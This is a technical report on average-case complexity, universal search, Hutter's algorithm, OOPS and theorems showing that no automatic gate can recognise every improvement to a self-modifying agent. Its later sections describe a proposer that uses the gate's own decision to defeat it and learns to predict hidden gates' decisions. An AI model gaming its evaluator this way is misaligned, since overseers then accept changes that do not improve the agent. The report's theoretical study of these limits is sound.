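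Their *errorless heuristic scheme* takes a permitted failure rate δ as an extra input, reports failure on at most a fraction δ of inputs, and runs in time polynomial in n/δ. A problem has such a scheme exactly when some program solves it in average polynomial time. Stopping that program after (p(n)/δ)^(1/ε) steps, and reporting failure if it hasn't finished, gives a scheme. The limit on long runs ensures that at most a fraction δ of inputs fail. Conversely, running a scheme with δ = 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, until it gives an answer, solves the problem in average polynomial time. Each round may take several times as long as the one before, but at most a fraction 1/2^k of inputs need more than k rounds.

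An agent can install an errorless heuristic at little risk, because it can run the old program whenever the new one fails to answer. Every answer is still correct, and the agent loses only the time spent on failed attempts.

If the new program gives wrong answers instead, the agent can't detect when to call the old one. Suppose the old program takes 10 seconds per task, and the new one takes 1 second but gives a wrong answer on 2% of tasks. The change saves 9 seconds per task and loses 2% of the correct answers. Assuming a wrong answer is no worse than none, the change is an improvement on average only if a correct answer is worth less than 9/0.02 = 450 seconds of computing.

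On some problems, the agent can check a program's output and report a failure instead of returning a wrong answer. For example, if the program claims to have found values that make a formula true, the agent can test them in the formula. This check can't catch a program that wrongly claims no such values exist, because it gives the agent no values to test.

The difference matters most when the agent replaces its own gate. A gate that gives up on some candidates can remain sound by rejecting them, but one that makes mistakes may accept a program worse than the incumbent.

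Both kinds of failure rate depend on D, which may change. A condition from average-case complexity theory limits how much they can rise when it does. D *dominates* a new distribution D′ up to a factor p if D′(x) ≤ p × D(x) for every input x. Any set of inputs with probability δ under D then has probability at most pδ under D′. For example, if a program fails on 0.1% of an agent's tasks, and later no task is more than 20 times as common as it was, the program will fail on at most 2%. The same bound applies to wrong answers, reported failures and runs that exceed a time limit.

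### Averaging over every possible source of tasks

An agent that doesn't know its task distribution could average over every computable source of tasks, giving more weight to simpler ones. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) of a string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it, and the *universal distribution* gives x a probability of about 2^(−K(x)). This distribution dominates every computable distribution up to a constant factor, so a low failure rate under it would carry over to all of them.

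Unfortunately, as Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved in 1992, average-case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity up to a constant factor. For any program that always halts, the worst input of length n can be described as "the first input of length n on which this program takes longest". Given n, this description needs a fixed number of bits, c, most of which specify the program. Among inputs of length n, the worst one therefore has a probability of at least about 2^(−c), however large n is. The average running time is then at least about 2^(−c) times the worst-case running time, and it can't exceed the worst case.

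For example, one version of quicksort splits a list into the items below and above its first item, then sorts each part the same way. The average number of comparisons grows as n log n when the items are in random order, but a list that is already sorted takes about n²/2. A sorted list is very easy to describe, so its share of the universal distribution over lists of length n doesn't shrink to zero as n grows, and the average under that distribution grows as n².

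Bogdanov and Trevisan prove a related theorem about programs that may give wrong answers. They apply the universal distribution separately to the inputs of each length n. If some program decides a problem L, however slowly, and a polynomial-time program errs on L with probability at most 1/n³, then L is in P, which means a polynomial-time program can solve it on every input.

The proof again relies on short descriptions. If the program errs on an input of length n, that input has probability at most 1/n³, so its shortest description has at least 3 log₂ n bits. But "the first input of length n on which the program errs" describes one such input in about log₂ n + 2 log₂ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. For large n, this is fewer than 3 log₂ n bits, a contradiction. The program therefore errs on only finitely many inputs, and a table can correct those.

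An agent that averages over all computable task sources, weighted by simplicity, therefore cannot get an average that grows more slowly than the worst case. If it wants an average that grows as n log n, it needs a program whose worst case grows as n log n. But the average and the worst case can still differ by a large constant factor. If the description takes 1,000 bits, the theorem ensures only that the average is at least 2^(−1000) of the worst case, which is no practical restriction at any input size the agent will meet.

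Excluding sources that take too long to produce their tasks avoids the theorem. A program's worst input may have a short description, but finding the input from that description could require searching all 2ⁿ possibilities. The *computational depth* of a string is, roughly, the difference in length between the shortest program that prints it quickly and the shortest that prints it at all. Fast sources rarely produce deep strings. *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2025) reports earlier work showing that depth determines how slow an average-case algorithm can be. An algorithm that runs in average polynomial time under every samplable distribution may take time exponential in an input's depth. The agent can then gain from averaging, because it no longer has to guarantee speed on inputs that a fast source would hardly ever produce.

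### Why nobody can usually prove that a program is nearly optimal

Proving that a program is close to the best possible on average requires showing that no other program is much better, including programs nobody has thought of. For sorting by comparisons, the entropy of the sorted order gives a lower bound on the average number of comparisons any program needs. For most problems, no comparable bound is known. A proof that some NP problem is hard on average would also prove that P and NP differ, because if they were equal, a polynomial-time program could solve that problem on every input.

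In cryptography, a *one-way function* is easy to compute but hard to reverse on random inputs. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody knows a fast way to recover the primes from their product. If one-way functions exist, then some NP problems with samplable distributions are hard on average, which in turn would mean that P and NP differ. Bogdanov and Trevisan believe that all three statements are true, but nobody knows how to prove the converse of either implication.

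In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described the possibilities as five worlds, any of which might be ours:

| World | What is true there |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, so every NP problem is easy on all inputs |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but all are easy on average under samplable distributions |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions |
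| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography is impossible |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography is possible |

Public-key cryptography lets two people communicate secretly without having agreed on a secret key in advance.

Suppose an agent has improved its SAT solver for years and can find no further gains. In Algorithmica or Heuristica, a polynomial-time program exists that would solve almost all of the agent's tasks, even if nobody has found it. In the other three worlds, there may be no such program for the agent's task distribution. A proof that the current solver is close to optimal would often have to rule out some of these worlds, which researchers have been unable to do for decades.

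Bogdanov and Trevisan explain why it is difficult to rule out Heuristica, which would require proving that if P and NP differ, some NP problem is hard on average. For some larger classes, including the problems that programs can solve in exponential time, researchers have shown that worst-case hardness implies average-case hardness. The usual method takes a program that works on most inputs and builds one that works on all of them, by running the first program on several suitably random inputs. In earlier work, Bogdanov and Trevisan proved that this cannot work for NP-complete problems if the method chooses all those inputs in advance, unless a widely held conjecture about complexity classes is false. Methods that choose later inputs based on earlier outputs might still succeed.

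The average case is known to be as hard as the worst case for certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Miklós Ajtai proved in 1996 that any program that solves one such problem on average can be turned into one that solves a related problem on every input. An agent that found a polynomial-time solution for typical lattice tasks of this kind would therefore also make a breakthrough in worst-case complexity. But the related worst-case problems are not known to be NP-complete, so Ajtai's theorem doesn't settle which of the five worlds is ours.

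An agent can still prove that one particular program is better than another. To show that J(q) > J(p), it needs a lower bound on q's score that is higher than an upper bound on p's. It already has both programs and can analyse or run them. The warehouse's certificate, for example, had to cover only insertion sort and merge sort, whereas a proof that insertion sort was within 10% of the best possible would have to account for every sorting method. However, an agent can make a long series of proved improvements and still be far from the optimum.

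### Optimal estimates with limited computing time

An agent often has to act before it can work out the exact answer to a question. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, asks what the best estimate would be for an agent with limited computing time. The paper's example is a bet on whether 7,614,829, a number on a passing car, is prime. It equals 271 × 28,099, so it isn't prime, but a passer-by has no time to find that out. About 1 in 16 numbers of that size are prime. This one isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, which raises the estimate to between 20% and 25%. With more time, the passer-by could test more divisors and improve the estimate.

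Kosoy measures the quality of an estimate by its squared error. If a program is estimating whether a number is prime, and a quarter of similar numbers are prime, an estimate of 25% has an expected squared error of 0.1875, while estimates of 0% and 50% both have an expected error of 0.25. A program therefore scores best by reporting the probability it can justify.

Let f(x) be the correct answer for input x, which could be 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", or any other number within fixed limits. In the simplest version of the definition, a polynomial-time program P is an *optimal polynomial-time estimator* if, for every polynomial-time program Q,

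E[ (P(x) − f(x))² ] ≤ E[ (Q(x) − f(x))² ] + ε(k)

where k is the size of the problem and x comes from the distribution for that size. The allowance ε(k) can depend on Q, but it has to be *negligible*, which means that it eventually falls below 1/k, 1/k², and every other inverse power of k. P therefore has to match the accuracy of every polynomial-time rival, including one that runs for k¹⁰⁰ steps when P runs for k². The definition says nothing about which program is faster. Levin's universal search, by contrast, is optimal in running time.

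An optimal estimator may be useless. Kosoy shows that if one-way functions exist, then for some problems a program that answers 1/2 to every question is optimal. The correct answer to each question is 0 or 1, but no polynomial-time program can predict it noticeably better than a coin toss. As this example suggests, proving that a particular program is optimal usually requires proving that the problem is hard, and such proofs are rarely available.

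Kosoy avoids this difficulty by proving that an optimal estimator exists without first knowing how accurate it is. The main condition is that a polynomial-time program can generate random questions from approximately the right distribution, each with an answer that is approximately right on average. Such a program can exist even if answering a given question is hard. For example, a program can choose two primes and multiply them, then use the primes to determine whether the product's smaller prime factor ends in 7. The estimator also needs enough random bits. The estimators it is compared with may use a short precomputed hint whose length grows with the logarithm of the problem size and computing budget. If the program that generates the questions needs no hint, the optimal estimator doesn't need one either.

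Given a budget of k steps per run, the estimator lists every program of up to about log₂ k bits and tests each on the same sample of questions. It then uses the program with the smallest squared error to answer the real question. The number of test questions is the fourth power of the maximum program length, which is large enough that, for large k, it is very unlikely that any listed program does much better on the test than it would on average. In this report's terms, the proposer offers every short program and the gate chooses the one with the best test result.

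The method requires too much computation to be practical. With a budget of a million steps, the maximum program length is 19 bits, which leaves about a million programs to test on 130,321 questions each. At a million steps per run, the search could take more than 10¹⁷ steps, and 19 bits is too short for almost any useful program.

The existence theorem also uses a weaker standard of accuracy than the definition above. The allowance depends on the computing budget as well as the problem size, and only a weighted sum over all budgets has to stay small. The estimator could do much worse than a rival until its budget reaches about n^(log₂ n) steps, or more. For n = 1,000, that is about 10³⁰ steps. The theorem shows that a general method can eventually compete with every efficient rival, but it gives no reason to expect good estimates at a realistic budget.

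Some problems have no optimal estimator unless it can use a hint. Suppose all questions of a given size have the same yes-or-no answer, but no efficient program can work out that answer from the size. A one-bit hint for each size would supply it. Kosoy shows that an estimator that is optimal against rivals without hints must also be optimal against rivals with hints of constant length. An optimal estimator for this problem would therefore have to be almost perfect, which by assumption no efficient program can be without a hint.

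A problem can have essentially only one optimal estimator, since Kosoy proves that any two give nearly the same estimates on average. An agent that already had an optimal estimator could still look for a faster one, but no polynomial-time replacement could make its estimates noticeably more accurate on large instances.

### Universal prediction if NP is easy on average

Kosoy's theorem and the statistical guarantees in the previous section assume the agent can draw independent questions from a fixed distribution. Many agents instead receive a stream of data in which each item depends on earlier ones. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a method that predicts the next item in any computable stream by giving more weight to continuations with shorter descriptions. But the method requires exact Kolmogorov complexities, which no program can compute.

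Hirahara and Nanashima construct an efficient counterpart under the assumption that a randomised polynomial-time program can approximate a time-limited version of Kolmogorov complexity, in which the shortest program has to finish within t steps. This assumption holds if NP is easy on average, as it would be in Heuristica. Suppose that an unknown randomised program, s bits long, produces m items within t steps. They prove that if m is at least a constant times s/(ε²δ), then on a randomly chosen round, with probability at least 1 − δ, the predicted distribution for the next item is within ε of the true one, meaning that the probabilities they give to any event differ by at most ε.

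For a source of 1,000 bits, with ε and δ both 0.1, the formula gives a million rounds times an unspecified constant. The algorithm also needs limits on s and t in advance. Its running time is at most a polynomial in 1/ε and t^(1/δ), so it is polynomial in t only if δ stays fixed. With δ = 0.1 and a source that runs for 1,000 steps, t^(1/δ) is 10³⁰.

The main difficulty is computationally deep data, which would make the prediction step too slow. A source with s bits of code can produce only about s bits of depth in its entire output. Hirahara and Nanashima therefore divide the stream into blocks. For each block, the algorithm looks for short, fast programs that can read everything before it. These programs can reuse deep information from earlier blocks, so most blocks contain little that is both new and deep.

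The same method can choose actions. In each round, an agent selects a rule for what to do, then incurs a loss that depends on its action and what happens next. If NP is easy on average, the number of possible actions isn't too large, and the losses have a known upper limit, then an efficient program can choose a rule whose expected loss is within ε of the best possible on almost all rounds. This holds for every source program of limited length and running time, even though the assumption concerns only average difficulty. But the source produces the same stream whatever the agent does, so the result doesn't cover an agent whose actions change the tasks it meets later.

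A weaker guarantee requires the predictions to be good only for most source programs. According to Hirahara and Nanashima, earlier work showed that efficient prediction of this kind is possible exactly when there are no one-way functions. It is therefore possible in Pessiland but not in Minicrypt or Cryptomania, where fast sources can produce streams that no efficient program can predict well. If one-way functions exist, as modern encryption requires, an efficient agent can have a guarantee about its predictions only if it assumes more about its source than that the source is short and fast.

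## Optimal up to a constant: how much room is left to improve

For most problems, an agent can't prove that its program is close to the best possible, because nobody knows a good lower bound on the time the problem needs. A few programs get around this by searching through all other programs while they work, so no other program can beat them by more than a constant factor, whatever the true lower bound is. Computer scientists call these programs *asymptotically optimal* because their running time grows no faster than the best program's as tasks get larger. Whether an agent that starts with such a program has reason to modify itself depends on the size of the constant.

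### Levin's universal search

In 1973 Levin described a search method for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number. The search runs every possible program in parallel and checks each one's output. A program p that is l(p) bits long gets a share 2^(−l(p)) of the computing time, so each extra bit halves the share. The search stops at the first output that passes the check.

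No computer can run infinitely many programs at once, so Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, describes the search in rounds:

1. Set a time limit T of one step.
2. Run each program p for at most 2^(−l(p)) × T steps, including the time to check its output. Skip programs too long to get a single step.
3. If no output passes the check, double T and go back to step 2.

The shares add up to at most 1, provided that no program is the beginning of another, so a round takes at most T steps. Suppose that p finds a solution and checks it in t steps. It succeeds once its share of the round reaches t, which happens when T is about 2^(l(p)) × t. All the earlier rounds together take less time than the last one, so the total is

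search time ≈ 2^(l(p)) × t

up to a small constant factor. This limit applies to every program that solves the task, so the search is at least as fast as the best combination of length and speed allows. A 10-bit program that takes 5,000 steps gives a limit of about 5.1 million steps. A 15-bit program that takes 100 steps gives a lower limit, about 3.3 million.

The factor 2^(l(p)) depends on the program but not on the input. The search time therefore grows at the same rate as the fastest program's running time, and the same factor bounds the average slowdown under any task distribution.

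For a 100-bit program, however, which is only about 12 characters of text, the factor is about 1.3 × 10^30. If the program solves a task in a microsecond, the search could take 4 × 10^16 years, roughly three million times the age of the universe.

A better search method could reduce this factor but not the growth rate. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) discusses a cruder search that puts all programs in a list. The first program gets every second step, the second gets every second step that remains, and so on. Levin's search is itself on this list, as is any cleverer search the agent might invent later, so each can be faster than the crude search by at most a constant factor.

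### Hutter's algorithm

Levin's search can't finish faster than the time it takes to check an answer, and some problems have no quick check. Hutter's algorithm, called M, avoids the need for one by looking for proofs about programs. It starts with a program p* that solves the problem, perhaps slowly, and runs three processes in parallel:

- Process A gets 10% of the time and goes through all possible proofs. Whenever a proof shows that some program p always gives the same output as p* and takes at most t_p(x) steps on input x, A adds p and its time bound to a list.
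- Process B gets 10% of the time and calculates the listed time bounds for the current input.
- Process C gets 80% of the time and runs the program with the lowest bound found so far. It stops the run after 1 step, then 2, then 4, and so on, each time starting again with whichever program is now best, until one finishes.

Hutter proves that, for every program p with such a proof,

time_M(x) ≤ 5 × t_p(x) + d_p × (time to calculate t_p(x)) + c_p

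where c_p and d_p depend on p but not on x. The factor of 5 comes from process C. Its repeated runs can take up to four times the bound, and it has only 80% of the computing time, which gives 4/0.8 = 5. Calculating a bound such as n³ takes very little time, so for large inputs the first term dominates. Schmidhuber reports that Hutter later found a way to bring the factor as close to 1 as desired.

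The usual way to multiply two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ steps. Nobody knows whether some method needs only about n² log n steps. If such a method exists and the required proofs about it exist, M already multiplies sufficiently large matrices in at most about five times that method's running time.

The difficulty is how large "sufficiently large" has to be. If the shortest suitable proof is L bits long, c_p is about 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², times an unspecified constant. Even for a proof of 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, c_p is more than 10^300 steps. The usual method takes that long only for matrices with about 10^100 rows, so on smaller matrices no faster method could save enough time to make up for c_p.

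On any real matrix, p* finishes long before process A finds a useful proof. M then only runs p*, with interruptions, on 80% of the computer's time, which can take almost four times as long as running p* alone. An agent that began with the "optimal" program M would improve its performance score by replacing M with p*.

Hutter notes that an agent with many tasks of the same kind can save the progress of its proof search, so c_p adds to its total running time only once. That doesn't help if c_p is 10^300 steps. He also suggests that better theorem provers could replace the listing of all proofs and reduce c_p.

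The guarantee also excludes some programs that work. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that "well-defined" requires solutions with a formal proof of correctness and a time bound that is provable and quick to calculate. M ignores any program without a proof of correctness, even one that always works. If a program has the proof but no convenient time bound, M can use its actual running time as the bound, but the leading factor then rises from 5 to 5 + d_p. Since d_p is 40 × 2^(l(p) + l(t_p)), where l(t_p) is the length of the program that calculates the bound, this factor is even larger than Levin's.

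M doesn't meet its own standard of proof either. If the system that M searches could prove that M always gives the same output as p*, it could also prove its own consistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules this out if the system is consistent. So an agent that accepted only replacements proved equivalent in that system would have to reject M.

### Learning from earlier searches

Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm, in their basic forms, start from nothing on each new task. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver, or OOPS, uses solutions to earlier tasks to make later searches shorter. It works through a series of tasks in order and permanently stores each successful program. For each new task, it divides its time between two versions of Levin's search:

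- Half the time goes to programs that begin with the most recent successful program. OOPS tests these only on the new task, because on the earlier tasks the stored part finishes before the computer reaches any added instructions.
- The other half goes to programs that start afresh. If the aim is one program for the whole series, OOPS tests these on every task so far.

In OOPS, new programs can call stored programs, or copy and edit them. If a solution needs 100 bits from scratch but only 20 when it can call a stored program, Levin's factor falls from about 10^30 to about a million. A program's first few instructions can also change how likely the search is to add each later instruction, so OOPS can find better ways to search as well as better solutions.

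OOPS uses the probability of a program in place of 2^(−l(p)). If a solution p takes k steps and has probability P(p) given the stored programs, OOPS finds a solution within about 8k/P(p) steps, ignoring hardware overheads. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2, one each for dividing the time, repeating rounds and resetting the memory after failed tests.

Schmidhuber and colleagues had earlier tried a simpler method that raised the probability of successful programs and lowered that of all others. This could make the next search much slower if the task was different. Adding a program to the OOPS store never lowers the probability of a fresh program that could already run, so unhelpful experience slows later searches only a little.

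The order of the tasks still matters. OOPS doesn't generate easier practice tasks, and a badly chosen series can take longer to solve than the final task alone. Useful code also becomes harder to find as the store grows.

### The Towers of Hanoi experiment

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which for 30 disks is more than a billion. A short recursive program can produce all these moves. It moves every disk but the largest to the spare peg, moves the largest, then moves the others on top of it, using the same procedure for each smaller stack.

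On a personal computer, OOPS failed to solve the Hanoi puzzle for more than three disks within about a week. Schmidhuber then gave it 30 easier tasks first, to teach it something about recursion. The nth of these tasks was to write n ones followed by n twos, with a single program that also worked for all smaller n. The next 30 tasks were the Hanoi puzzles with 1 to 30 disks, again with a single program that also worked for all smaller sizes.

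After about 0.3 days, while working on the sixth task, OOPS found a program that wrote the ones and twos for every n. It solved the one-disk puzzle almost immediately, but took more than a day to find a program for two disks. About three days into the run, it found a program for three disks that also worked for any number of disks. The whole run took four days and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

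The Hanoi program has ten instructions. The first three raise the probability of every instruction in the stored program for ones and twos, including those that begin, call and end a recursive procedure. The other seven use these instructions to build the Hanoi procedure. The complete program had a probability of 9.3 × 10^(−11) with the boost, compared with 4.5 × 10^(−14) for the seven essential instructions without it. The ratio is about 2,000, which Schmidhuber reports as an acceleration by "a factor of 1000 or so". He inferred this from the probabilities and did not time the search without the boost, which he estimated would have taken several years.

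Schmidhuber openly reports that he gave OOPS the number of disks, a number for each peg, an instruction that moved a disk from the source peg to the destination, and two instructions that exchanged the roles of pegs. The language already had instructions for recursion. These are nearly all the parts of the textbook solution, although OOPS had to find them among 73 instructions and put them in the right order. He also raised the initial probability of the instructions needed to refer to the Hanoi operations, and of the one that boosts instructions from stored programs.

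His own calculation suggests that the choice of language mattered more than the learning. If the language had contained only the instructions the Hanoi procedure uses, the procedure's probability would have been 1.2 × 10^(−6), about 13,000 times higher than after the learned boost, but a designer would have to know the solution to choose those instructions.

In the experiment, a stored program greatly shortened a later search, but this one case doesn't show that gains of this size are common. In the same run, the solutions to the first five tasks didn't help find the general program for ones and twos.

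Faster hardware would allow only slightly larger jumps between tasks. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limit of speed, might in one minute find a new 200-bit program that runs for 10^20 steps. He expects 300-bit programs of this kind to stay out of reach for centuries.

### Problems with no fastest program

So far, "optimal" has meant close to the fastest program. In 1967 Manuel Blum proved that some problems have no fastest program, even if a constant factor doesn't count. His speedup theorem lets us choose any computable function r, such as r(t) = 2^t. There is then a computable function f such that, for every program p that computes f, another program q also computes f and satisfies

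r(time_q(x)) ≤ time_p(x)

on all but finitely many inputs x. With r(t) = 2^t, if p takes 2^1000 steps on one of these inputs, q takes at most 1,000. The theorem also applies to q, so a third program is faster still, and so on without end.

Asperti (2015), in *The Speedup Theorem in a Primitive Recursive Framework*, gives a computer-checked version of the proof. The proof builds f from a numbered list of all programs. To calculate f(x), we run each program numbered below x on the input x, with larger time allowances for lower-numbered programs. We make f(x) differ from the output of every program that finishes within its allowance for the first time. A program that computes f can therefore never finish within its allowance on an input above its own number, because f would then differ from its output.

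Suppose program 50 computes f. A faster program can skip programs 0 to 50, which have the largest allowances. Each of them affects f on at most one input, so a table with at most 51 entries can correct the answers. The proof sets the allowances so that the remaining work takes far less time than program 50.

Problems with large speedups of this kind are very artificial. *Blum's Speed-Up Theorem* (Weisstein) describes a yes-or-no problem for which any running time T can be reduced to the order of ln T. We can repeat that reduction as often as we like, but every program still needs time to read its input. So on long enough inputs of length n, every program for the problem takes more than 2ⁿ steps, more than 2^(2ⁿ), and more than any fixed tower of powers. In his survey *Ten Years of Speedup*, van Emde Boas (1975) thought it highly unlikely that any interesting mathematical theory would have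 speedup on almost all inputs.

### Finding the faster program

By the theorem, a faster program exists, but an agent also has to find it. In the example, the agent would have to fill in the table, which requires knowing which of programs 0 to 50 will ever finish within their allowance. A program that hasn't yet finished within its allowance might do so on the next input or never.

Van Emde Boas points out that it is enough to know how many of them will, since a program can count them as they appear and stop once it reaches that number. The count is between 0 and 51, so the agent can write down 52 candidates, one of which is certain to be correct and much faster, but it has no general way to tell which one.

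Blum (1971), in *On effective procedures for speeding up algorithms*, showed that if r grows fast enough, no computable procedure can turn every program for f into one that is faster by r. For some functions with a stronger form of speedup, there is no computable limit on how long the faster program's code has to be. If the agent tolerates wrong answers on finitely many inputs, a computable procedure can find faster programs for such problems, but the agent won't know in advance which answers are wrong.

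Blum's theorem is consistent with Hutter's because Hutter's algorithm, M, considers only programs it can prove correct. M is itself a program for f, so by Blum's theorem another program is faster by much more than a constant factor on almost all inputs. M's proof system cannot prove this faster program correct, since M would otherwise find the proof and come within a constant factor of that program's speed. An agent that accepts only changes proved correct in that system will miss every such improvement.

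An agent can sometimes compute an endless series of improvements if each needs to be faster on only some inputs. Van Emde Boas gives an example from Juris Hartmanis. Each input consists of a program's code y, a separator # and some text. The correct answer is "yes" if program y, run on this whole input, exceeds a certain memory limit or answers "no".

Suppose that y is a program that solves this problem. On an input that begins with its own code followed by #, it can't answer within the memory limit, because answering "no" would make "yes" correct and answering "yes" would make "no" correct. It must exceed the limit, so the correct answer to every input that begins with y# is "yes". The agent can add a line that gives this answer immediately. The new program has different code, z, and exceeds the limit on inputs that begin with z#, so the agent can keep making changes of this kind forever.

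Each change is correct, and the agent can find it without searching, but it helps only on tasks that begin with the agent's own previous code. If that code is 1,000 bits long and the inputs are random bits, about one task in 10^301 begins with it.

Recognising the theorems of arithmetic is a more natural problem that also allows endless computable speedups. According to van Emde Boas, a computer can take any program that recognises these theorems and construct another that is much faster on infinitely many of them. Running the two programs in parallel is never much slower than running the old one alone. The gain in average performance again depends on how often the agent meets the theorems it can now recognise faster.

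### Keeping the guarantee while removing the constant

An agent that starts with Levin's search can usually improve a lot as soon as it has solved one task. Suppose the search finds a 40-bit program that works on a whole family of tasks. Repeating the search for each task could take about 2^40, or a trillion, times as long as running the program directly. Both running times grow at the same rate on this family, so asymptotic optimality doesn't distinguish the two methods, but running the program directly gets a much better performance score.

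The agent can use the program without proving that it will work on every future task. It gives half its time to the program and half to the universal search, and accepts the first answer that passes the check. Schmidhuber recommends the same division of time for choosing between two ordinary search methods. The combination takes at most about twice as long as the better of the two, so on any task the agent risks a slowdown by a factor of about 2 for a possible speedup by a factor of a trillion.

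This approach works only if answers are easy to check and a failed attempt does no harm. Schmidhuber (2003) claims in *Gödel Machines* that his Gödel machine can reduce the hidden constants more generally, if it can prove that doing so is useful.

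## Why no automatic check can recognise every improvement

When an agent can't easily check answers, a gate has to decide whether a candidate is better from its code and whatever tests there is time to run. Moser and colleagues prove that no gate can always decide correctly if the candidate may be any program and the score sets no limit on running time.

### The model

In this model, an agent is a program that may return an output for a given input or run forever. The score J need not be computable. The gate V reads the code of the incumbent p and the candidate q, then returns 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it. V must be a program that always halts, because an agent can't use a gate that might never return a result. A perfect gate would be sound and complete, so V(p, q) would equal 1 exactly when J(q) > J(p).

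The proof uses a score based on only one task. A program scores 1 if it eventually halts and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and 0 otherwise. Running time does not affect the score.

Even this score can be hard to determine. Suppose the incumbent always outputs 0, so its score is 0. The candidate searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and outputs 1 if it finds one. Goldbach's conjecture, proposed in 1742, says that no such number exists. The candidate is an improvement if and only if the conjecture is false, and if the conjecture is true, no amount of testing will show that it is. A programmer could build the right answer to this one question into a gate, but a perfect gate would need the right answer to every question of this kind.

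### A candidate that does the opposite

Theorem 1 states that no perfect gate exists for this score. To prove it, suppose that V is one, and let p be a program that outputs 0. Now consider a candidate q that does the following on input 0:

1. It runs V(p, q), which gives the gate's decision about q itself.
2. If the gate accepts q, it outputs 0.
3. If the gate rejects q, it outputs 1.

V always halts, so q does too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and scores no higher than p, so V has accepted a candidate that isn't an improvement. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and scores higher than p, so V has rejected an improvement. V is wrong either way, and the same argument applies to any other gate.

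The first step requires q to use its own code, which is possible by Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem, from 1938. For any computable rule f that turns one program into another, some program e behaves exactly like f(e). Here f turns any program e into the program "run V(p, e) and output the opposite", so there is a program q that behaves like "run V(p, q) and output the opposite". Programs that print their own code use the same method. A program can't contain a complete copy of itself, since it would have to be longer than itself, so these programs contain a template with a gap and instructions to fill the gap with a copy of the template.

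Moser and colleagues show that the argument works for any score that depends only on a program's outputs and gives at least one program a higher value than another. The candidate q imitates the worse program if the gate accepts q and the better one if the gate rejects q. A score that penalises running time doesn't qualify, because it also counts the time q takes to run the gate before imitating either program.

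### How much of this is Rice's theorem

In his 1951 dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice proved that if a property depends only on what a program outputs, and some programs have it while others don't, no program that always halts can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property. For a given incumbent p, "scores higher than p" is such a property, so Theorem 1 follows directly. Yampolskiy had already identified Rice's theorem in 2015 as an obstacle to searching through programs for a more intelligent one.

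Moser and colleagues acknowledge that Theorem 1 is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem, and they claim no new mathematical techniques. They say they add an explicit candidate that defeats the gate, a theorem about searching for improvements, and conditions under which the guarantees hold again. The explicit candidate, q, is mainly a new interpretation, since one standard proof of Rice's theorem uses the recursion theorem to build the same kind of program. In this interpretation, q uses the gate's decision to defeat it, much as a proposer might learn to satisfy an evaluator without improving the agent.

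Another standard proof reaches the same conclusion with candidates that don't refer to the gate. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program a, whether a eventually halts. For any a, a proposer can write the candidate "run a, then output 1", which beats the incumbent if and only if a halts. A perfect gate would therefore solve this halting problem, so no such gate can exist.

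One defence that Moser and colleagues discuss is to generate candidates without any knowledge of the gate, which stops a proposer from aiming at the gate's mistakes. But a gate that has to classify every candidate of the form "run a, then output 1" will still misclassify some of them.

### Looking for just one improvement

An agent could use a searcher instead of judging every possible program. The searcher goes through the proposer's list and returns one improvement, or reports "none" if the list doesn't contain any. By Theorem 2, no searcher that always halts can do this for every proposer, even if it can read the proposer's code.

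This follows from Theorem 1. For any candidate q, there is a proposer that offers q first and the incumbent p every time after that. Since p is not an improvement on itself, a correct searcher would return q if q was better than p and report "none" otherwise. A searcher that worked for every proposer could therefore serve as a perfect gate.

Moser and colleagues' proof uses a proposer whose list of candidates is designed to make the searcher fail. The first candidate runs the searcher on the proposer's own code, then outputs 0 if the searcher chose this candidate and 1 if it didn't. If the searcher chooses this candidate, it has returned a program no better than the incumbent. Otherwise it has missed an improvement, because every other item on the list is the incumbent. The paper comes with versions of its three theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof.

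### Random, hidden and stateful gates

Real gates are often less predictable than V, but the theorem extends to gates that make random choices, even though q can't be written to predict whether such a gate will accept. Suppose a random gate gives the right answer with probability at least 2/3 for every pair of programs, and always halts however its coin tosses come out. Because it always halts, it can make only a limited number of tosses for any given pair. If the limit is ten, an ordinary program can run the gate on all 1,024 possible sequences of tosses and calculate the exact probability that it accepts. Accepting whenever this probability is at least 1/2 would give a perfect gate with no randomness, which Theorem 1 rules out.

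Keeping the gate's code secret prevents a proposer from writing q deliberately, but q still exists, and another proposer might produce it by chance. A proposer may also learn to predict the gate's decisions from past ones or from a reviewer's comments. Secrecy can protect an agent against some proposers, but it doesn't make the gate perfect.

A gate with a memory may judge the same candidate differently at different times, but in each state of its memory it acts as an ordinary gate and so misjudges some candidate. Dividing the work between several agents, such as a proposer, a reviewer and a program that passes messages between them, does not help either. A single program can simulate them all, and the proof still applies as long as replacing the proposer can change the score.

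Moser and colleagues state that their theorems do not constrain a gate that consults a human, because such a gate is not a program that always halts. They call this "a design lesson rather than a loophole". The theorems don't show that a person would judge candidates any better, so a guarantee for such a gate would need separate evidence of the person's reliability.

### What a time limit restores

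The guarantees return if the score counts only what a program does within a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A gate can calculate this score by running p for at most T steps. Theorem 3 also limits the number of candidates to B and the time for producing each one to T_E steps. The searcher then works as follows:

1. Run the incumbent for at most T steps to find its score.
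2. Ask the proposer for a candidate, and skip it if it takes more than T_E steps to produce.
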